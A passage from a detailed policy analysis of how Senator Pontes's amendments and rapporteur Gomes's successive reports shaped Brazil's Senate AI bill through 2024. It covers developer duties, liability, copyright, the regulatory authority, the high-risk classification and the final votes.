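Pontes had suggested to Tauk in October that the decisions of machine-learning systems are hard to explain. This would be a fair objection to a broad right to explanation, but a much weaker one to the rest of the chapter, because a person can reconsider an application without knowing how the program ranked it. The bill also accepted another effective way of re-examining the decision if an operator could prove that human review was impossible.

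### New duties for developers

According to Campos Thomaz Advogados, the amendment would have required developers to notify the competent authority when they started developing an AI system, and to share their assessment reports. The bill required notice only for high-risk systems, which suppliers gave by sending the authority the preliminary and impact assessments. The preliminary assessment had to be ready before the system went on the market or into service, which could be long after development began.

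The law firm does not mention an exemption for low-risk systems, research or small companies. If there was none, a university group would have had to report a project before knowing whether it would work, and perhaps before knowing what it was for. It would also have been hard to say when development starts, since a team may train dozens of experimental models before deciding to build a product with one of them.

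This duty is hard to reconcile with Pontes's argument a month earlier that a law on the development of AI would soon be out of date. A duty to notify is much lighter than a rule about how to build a system and would not go out of date as quickly. It would also show the authority early on what companies were building, which could help a government that does not know where the technology is going. But it would apply during development, the stage he had wanted to leave unregulated. On this point his bill was closer than his speeches to the coalition's demand for responsibility from the design stage, although notifying an authority about a project does not make the project less discriminatory.

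The amendment also required watermarks in AI-generated content. The bill required companies to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system, but not to mark what the system produced. Watermarks address a problem Gomes later described, that realistic synthetic images and videos can defeat identity checks, damage reputations and mislead voters. They help most with content from companies that follow the law. A forger can use a tool that adds no watermark, so the absence of one would not show that a video was real.

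The watermark rule partly addressed a complaint that business groups were making that month. In its *Carta Aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023), an industry-led coalition objected that the Senate was moving too fast with Pacheco's bill. Its members included the technology federation Assespro, the São Paulo commerce federation and Demi Getschko, who had spoken at the October hearings. The coalition wanted Brazil to take account of developments abroad and technical progress, and pointed out that the jurists had delivered their draft in December 2022, only a month after Brazilians first got access to a generative AI platform.

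This was a better argument than Spíndola's claim in October that nobody knew of ChatGPT when the bill was proposed. The jurists had almost no time to see how the public would use generative AI, although Pacheco had five more months before he introduced their text. The bill did mention general-purpose systems, but only to require suppliers to include the intended uses in their preliminary assessment. The coalition's complaint does not support everything in Pontes's amendment, because he could have updated the law for generative AI without removing the rights of people refused a job or a loan by an older kind of system.

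### Liability and copyright

In October Pontes had objected that suppliers would be liable even for medical AI that outperformed doctors. According to a summary by Campos Thomaz Advogados, his own bill assigned civil liability to developers, operators and users based on the system's risk. The summary does not specify whether an injured person would have to prove fault, so it is unclear whether the bill resolved his objection.

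The bill had also made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable even when they were not at fault, but only in proportion to their part in the damage. They could avoid liability by proving that the victim or a third party was solely to blame. The bill's definition of an operator already covered anyone who used AI professionally, including a hospital or an employer, but not people who used it for personal purposes.

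Pontes may have named users separately to include those people, such as someone who uses a public tool to make a damaging fake video. Or he may have defined "operator" more narrowly than the bill did and used "users" to mean professionals such as doctors. Either reading would fit his view that people remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. Under the second, though, an injured patient might have to pursue a doctor as well as a company with far more money.

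Tying liability to risk would also have made the scoring method more important. In the hiring example, a score of 6 rather than 16 could change what a rejected applicant had to prove in court, so the company would have a financial reason to defend the lower score. The bill avoided that dispute for the uses it listed.

The amendment was stricter on copyright for many developers because it removed Article 42 of the bill. That article allowed research institutions, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to copy protected works for text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large collections. They could copy only as much as they needed, could not compete with the normal sale of the works and had to keep the copies secure. The article also permitted other analytical uses under further conditions. In his justification, Pacheco described data as a common good that should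 circulate for machine training without harming rights holders.

Campos Thomaz Advogados reports that Pontes removed this provision, so existing copyright law would have governed what AI developers could copy. The change suited writers and musicians who did not want a new exception, but it took away a protection that Brazilian universities could have used. This is surprising from a former science minister who wanted more national research, and neither summary gives a reason. Copyright was also the only heading of the work plan that Pontes had skipped in September, and no artist had yet spoken to the committee.

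### Public money, an authority and a council

The amendment's third chapter came closest to what Pontes had asked for at the hearings. According to Gomes, it committed the federal government to fund AI and create a programme for professional training, research and development. It also provided for an advanced cybersecurity programme, a subject Pontes had added to the work plan. The bill's main tool for encouraging innovation was the regulatory sandbox, which does not pay for researchers or train workers. Gomes mentions no amounts, and without a budget the commitment would have depended on later governments.

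On 25 October, Pontes had called a single regulator practically unworkable, but his amendment still had the federal government designate one competent authority. Campos Thomaz Advogados describes this authority as responsible for "ensuring, implementing, and monitoring compliance" throughout the country, which closely matches the bill's own definition.

The amendment also created a National Council on Artificial Intelligence (CNIA) to guide and supervise the development and use of AI. This may be the council of sector regulators that Pontes had promised to propose the day after his remark about a single regulator, but neither summary lists its members or explains whether it could overrule the authority. The bill was clearer about the authority's position, making it the central body for applying the law and requiring it to keep a permanent forum with the sector regulators. Under Pontes's text,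 a company could have faced the council as supervisor of AI, the authority as enforcer of the law, and the regulator of its own sector.

The authority would also have had to promote the industry it regulated. Gomes writes that the government would act through the authority to create public policies for AI and set targets for its development. The original bill also combined the two roles, by making its authority responsible for updating the national AI strategy, but it did not require development targets. An authority with targets to meet has a reason to be lenient with developers whose projects count towards them.

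## The rapporteur's successive texts and what they took from Pontes

In June 2024 Gomes accepted the statements of principle in Pontes's alternative bill and rejected the rest. Over the next six months Gomes's text moved closer to what Pontes wanted on risk, impact assessments and sector regulators. Pontes's later amendments account for some of that change, but other senators had tabled similar amendments, and Gomes usually credited several people at once or someone other than Pontes.

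### The April draft and the June report

Gomes presented a preliminary report on 24 April 2024, according to the committee's procedural record (Senado Federal, *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023*, 2023). After publishing a draft to collect suggestions and criticism, he filed a full report and substitute text on 7 June.

In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) kept most of the structure of Pacheco's bill, including the risk classes, the impact assessments and the penalties. He also kept the chapter of rights that Pontes had left out, but applied the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review only to high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects. He left precaution among the principles, despite Pontes's objection to applying it to innovation.

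On other points Gomes's text suited Pontes better. It exempted testing, development and research, as long as the system stayed off the market and served only a scientific purpose. Gomes also dropped the bill's special liability rules, which Pontes had criticised in October, and relied on the Civil Code and the consumer code instead. He wrote that experience had shown the two codes to be adequate.

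Gomes created a national system (SIA) in which a central authority would coordinate the sector regulators without being their superior. The system resembles the council of regulators that Pontes had described and the permanent forum that Wimmer wanted. Gomes mentioned neither, and presented the stronger role for sector regulators as an expansion of another senator's bill, on AI in medicine, law and the courts.

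Pontes had also proposed a watermark rule in November 2023, and Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed one in April 2024. Gomes adopted the idea and credited Cardoso. He also credited Cardoso for a guideline on encouraging training, which was much weaker than the public funding both senators had asked for. Gomes may therefore have taken more from Amendment No. 1 than his verdict on it suggests, or he may simply have worked from Cardoso's amendments, which were short and easy to insert.

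Senator Styvenson Valentim wanted the law to say that AI systems would always be auxiliary to human decision-making, which went further than Pontes's description of AI as an adviser to human decisions. Gomes rejected the proposal, replying that people build some systems to act without supervision, such as the automatic settings of a digital camera or equipment that protects electrical networks faster than a person could react. Valentim's rule would also be hard to apply to the automatic landing systems that Pontes had tested.

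### Pontes's other fourteen amendments

Gomes filed a new report on 18 June. By then senators had filed 55 amendments. He accepted sixteen in full and thirteen in part, and No. 1 was still among those accepted in part. Pontes filed twelve more amendments that day and another two on 3 July, according to the procedural record for Pacheco's bill.

| Amendment | Subject | Gomes on 4 July | Final decision |
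|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete alternative bill | Partly accepted | Partly accepted |
| 59 | Rights of affected people, human supervision | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 60 | Rights of affected people, human supervision | Rejected | Rejected |
| 62 | Scope, principles and definitions | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 67 | Scope, principles and definitions | Rejected | Accepted |
| 71 | Scope, principles and definitions | Rejected | Rejected |
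| 63, 65, 66 | Algorithmic impact assessment | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 64 | Complaints to agencies and courts | Rejected | Rejected |
| 70 | Civil liability | Rejected | Rejected |
| 61, 72, 128 | Copyright | Rejected | Rejected |
| 129 | Governance duties | Rejected | Rejected |

Gomes read out his first decisions on Pontes's fourteen amendments at the meeting of 4 July, as the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for that day show. He grouped them with other senators' amendments on the same subjects.

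The three on impact assessments mattered most to companies. Gomes defended public participation in the assessments, their publication and the hiring of outside consultants, so these were probably the requirements being challenged. He argued that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny, and said that trade secrets would limit what a firm had to publish.

No. 64 concerned the article that let people defend their rights before a public agency or in court. Gomes grouped it with an amendment by Viana and said both sought to delete or limit the article. He rejected both because the constitution already guarantees the right. On No. 59 and No. 60, he replied that he had already trimmed the basic rights and attached the heavier duties to high-risk systems. He rejected No. 70 partly because the Supreme Court and a reform of the Civil Code were already dealing with liability.

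Congresso em Foco reported that much of what Pontes proposed sought to loosen restrictions on research and development. That may describe the amendments on scope and impact assessments, but not No. 64, because a researcher gains little when a rejected job applicant loses an express right to complain.

### A narrower high-risk class

The July opinion also added a requirement to consider the probability and severity of harm to a person or group when classifying systems as high-risk. Pontes had used the same two factors in Amendment No. 1, but Gomes credited amendments by Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho and Vanderlan Cardoso. Gomes kept the list of high-risk uses and added the two factors to guide classification.

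All three senators had filed those amendments on 3 July, two days after the hearing on risk classes that Pontes had requested. The hearing may have given them the idea, in which case Pontes influenced the text indirectly. They could also have taken it from his amendment, which had been before the committee for seven months, or from business groups that wanted the same thing.

Gomes also narrowed the high-risk category that day. He revised the rules so that they would not classify entire sectors as high-risk, and he counted only significant damage as a reason for putting a system in that category. Systems that recommend or distribute content on a large scale would be high-risk only if they posed significant risks to the law's foundations. He also corrected the text to remove credit scoring from the high-risk list, though four weeks earlier he had written that it undeniably had important consequences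 for the people affected and should stay there.

Pontes was still not satisfied, and in his interview that month with Congresso em Foco he rated Gomes's text 60 on a scale where Pacheco's bill was zero and an ideal substitute was 100. He objected mainly to defining high risk by application. If the law treated all health AI as high-risk, he said, nobody in Brazil would develop even a system that examines mammograms to help a doctor decide.

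Gomes had partly supported this view in June, when he cited medical diagnosis as a field where human supervision already controlled the risks well enough. But diagnostic systems were still allowed under the high-risk class, and there is good reason to test a program that misses tumours before it is used. Pontes himself had described how pilots and drivers stop checking a machine they rely on, and a doctor who reads hundreds of mammograms with the same program could stop checking it too.

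### The case for waiting

Before Gomes read his opinion on 4 July, Pontes told the committee that Brazil needed a law to set limits and give companies legal certainty. He called risk-based regulation the best approach and said the process was going well. But he wanted the committee to work "without hurry", like a pilot who completes every procedure on the final approach, and asked for more time for ideas to settle before the vote.

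His reasons were mostly about what the law should leave out. He said senators should ask whether each provision would still be valid in ten years, because Congress is slow to amend laws. He thought other legislation already covered deepfakes. He also repeated his warning about fear, saying that people imagine AI doing things it cannot do, and gave the "somewhat extreme" example of a Terminator walking into the room and shooting.

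Gomes had spoken just before him and was less patient. He said he was willing to take more time, but that two years was already a long time in technology and the committee should at least move forward on what it had agreed. Otherwise, he said, negotiation became stalling or a boycott. He was complaining about groups that won a concession and immediately came back for another, not about Pontes, whom he thanked for requesting the hearings. He called having no law the worst regulation of all, with a few people ruling everyone and no obligations on anyone.

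Viana had planned the vote for 9 July, with Pontes's agreement, but that morning he announced that it would not take place. The Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for that day record him calling this "my decision" as chair. He complained that people were using claims of censorship to make money on social media, and said he would not hold the vote until the committee had clarified every disputed point.

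Two other senators were openly pressing for delay. Marcos Rogério had filed requests to postpone the debate and the vote, and Viana declared those requests moot in November. Izalci Lucas asked the committee to wait until after the recess because he feared that start-ups would take their work to other countries. Pontes's request for more hearings had helped slow the timetable, but Viana made the decision to postpone in July.

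After the missed vote, Pontes made his most direct argument for waiting. He told Congresso em Foco that large companies already had compliance systems, so a delay would not put the population at risk, and that it was foolish to want to move very fast. Because AI crosses borders, he said, the United Nations would ideally set general guidelines that each country could adapt.

The argument about compliance is weak. A compliance department makes sure a company follows the rules that apply to it. Data protection and consumer law already applied to AI, but companies did not yet have the bill's specific duties to test a hiring program for bias or assess its effects on applicants. Small firms may have no compliance department, and some of the most serious harms, such as wrongful arrests after mistaken facial matches, come from public bodies.

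In December, Senator Humberto Costa of the PT said that people who work through apps were already losing their work without knowing why, and he wanted a human to review such decisions. Until a law passed, these workers would go without that protection, while companies avoided the new duties and had more time to argue for lighter ones.

Pontes's better argument was that Congress risked writing bad rules that it would take years to correct. The extra months also helped more than one side. When Gomes presented the final text, he thanked the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation for their support, but also the cultural sector and Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

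In November Pontes asked the Senate to extend the committee's term, which it had already extended four times, most recently on 11 September for sixty days. According to the Senado Federal record of the committee, the Senate published his request on 11 November and approved it two days later. The request alone is weak evidence that he wanted to delay the bill, because the committee was running out of time and adopted a text 22 days after the extension.

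### What "partly accepted" meant

Gomes read his next supplementary opinion on 28 November. He now accepted No. 67 in full, having rejected it in July along with other amendments to the opening articles. On 3 December he filed another version, which listed Nos. 59, 62, 63, 65 and 66 as partly accepted. The committee postponed its meeting until 5 December, when he presented the final version. It differed from the previous one only in how it treated Marcos Rogério's amendment, a clause against interpreting the law in ways that would restrict free expression.

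Gomes explained the five partial acceptances at that last meeting, whose minutes and transcript are in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He presented them as corrections for amendments he had accepted without saying so in his earlier opinions. The changes may therefore have entered the text before December.

The rapporteur said that amendments 59 and 62, together with four by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, had led him to alter two articles, one on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems and the other on the law's scope and exceptions. Amendments 63, 65 and 66 were among ten that led him to remove "excessive requirements" (*"exigências excessivas"*) for impact assessments. He did not say which words came from which amendment.

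The rapporteur's attributions also contain errors. He credited Pontes with amendments No. 76 and No. 97, which the procedural record assigns to Marcos Rogério and Oliveira. In July he credited No. 128 to Cardoso, although the record lists Pontes as its author. Three of the ten amendments he cited on impact assessments had appeared under copyright in his July opinion.

Pontes's clearest gain was on impact assessments. He asked for changes to them, and Gomes, after first refusing, made the assessments lighter. But Gomes's group of ten amendments included some by five other senators, so he might well have made the same change without Pontes.

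### The final text on the points Pontes had raised

The final version went further on the preliminary assessment, in which a company works out its system's risk class. The June text had made the assessment compulsory, although sector regulators could simplify or waive it. By December it was only good practice. A company with a high-risk system still had the extra duties, but it could put the system into use without first checking whether they applied.

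Gomes's position on regulators ended up closer to Pontes's than to Wimmer's. Sector regulators would act in their own fields, and the central authority would step in only where an economic activity had no regulator. This settled who would deal with something like hiring software, which the October hearings had left open. Gomes credited amendments by Portinho and Mecias de Jesus.

Gomes kept the list of high-risk uses open, so regulators could still add to it, but they would have to justify each addition. He argued that a closed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky uses were not on it. He also added a clause requiring periodic studies of whether the law needed updating. The clause addresses Pontes's worry about obsolescence, although Gomes attributed it to amendments by Nelsinho Trad and Marcos Rogério.

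The largest late change was to the provisions on information integrity, which the June text had defined as information being predominantly accurate, consistent and reliable. Gomes took internet platforms' AI systems off the high-risk list, removed threats to information integrity from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, and deleted an article that applied the concept to generative AI.

Marcos Rogério had pushed for these deletions because he feared a "ministry of truth" that would decide which information was reliable. Costa answered that the issue was whether an AI product gives accurate information to the person who asked for it, not who spreads fake news. Pontes's July remarks about deepfakes were consistent with the deletions, but Gomes credited the deletions to Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas.

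### The votes and the Chamber

The committee approved the text on 5 December by a symbolic vote, in which senators who agree stay as they are and there is no roll call. Pontes was absent, and the minutes cite request 728/2024 to the Senate's governing board but give no reason.

Senators then tabled 45 more amendments for the full Senate, none in Pontes's name. On 10 December they withdrew 14 amendments and every request for a separate vote, including one from the leadership of Pontes's party. Gomes rejected the remaining amendments. The Senate adopted his text with one change of wording. Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta opposed it. The procedural record for Pacheco's bill lists only the opponents, so it does not show whether Pontes voted for the text or was in the chamber.

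The text then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Ribeiro's special committee was still considering it in October 2025. If the deputies change it, as Gomes expected when he presented his July opinion, it returns to the Senate.
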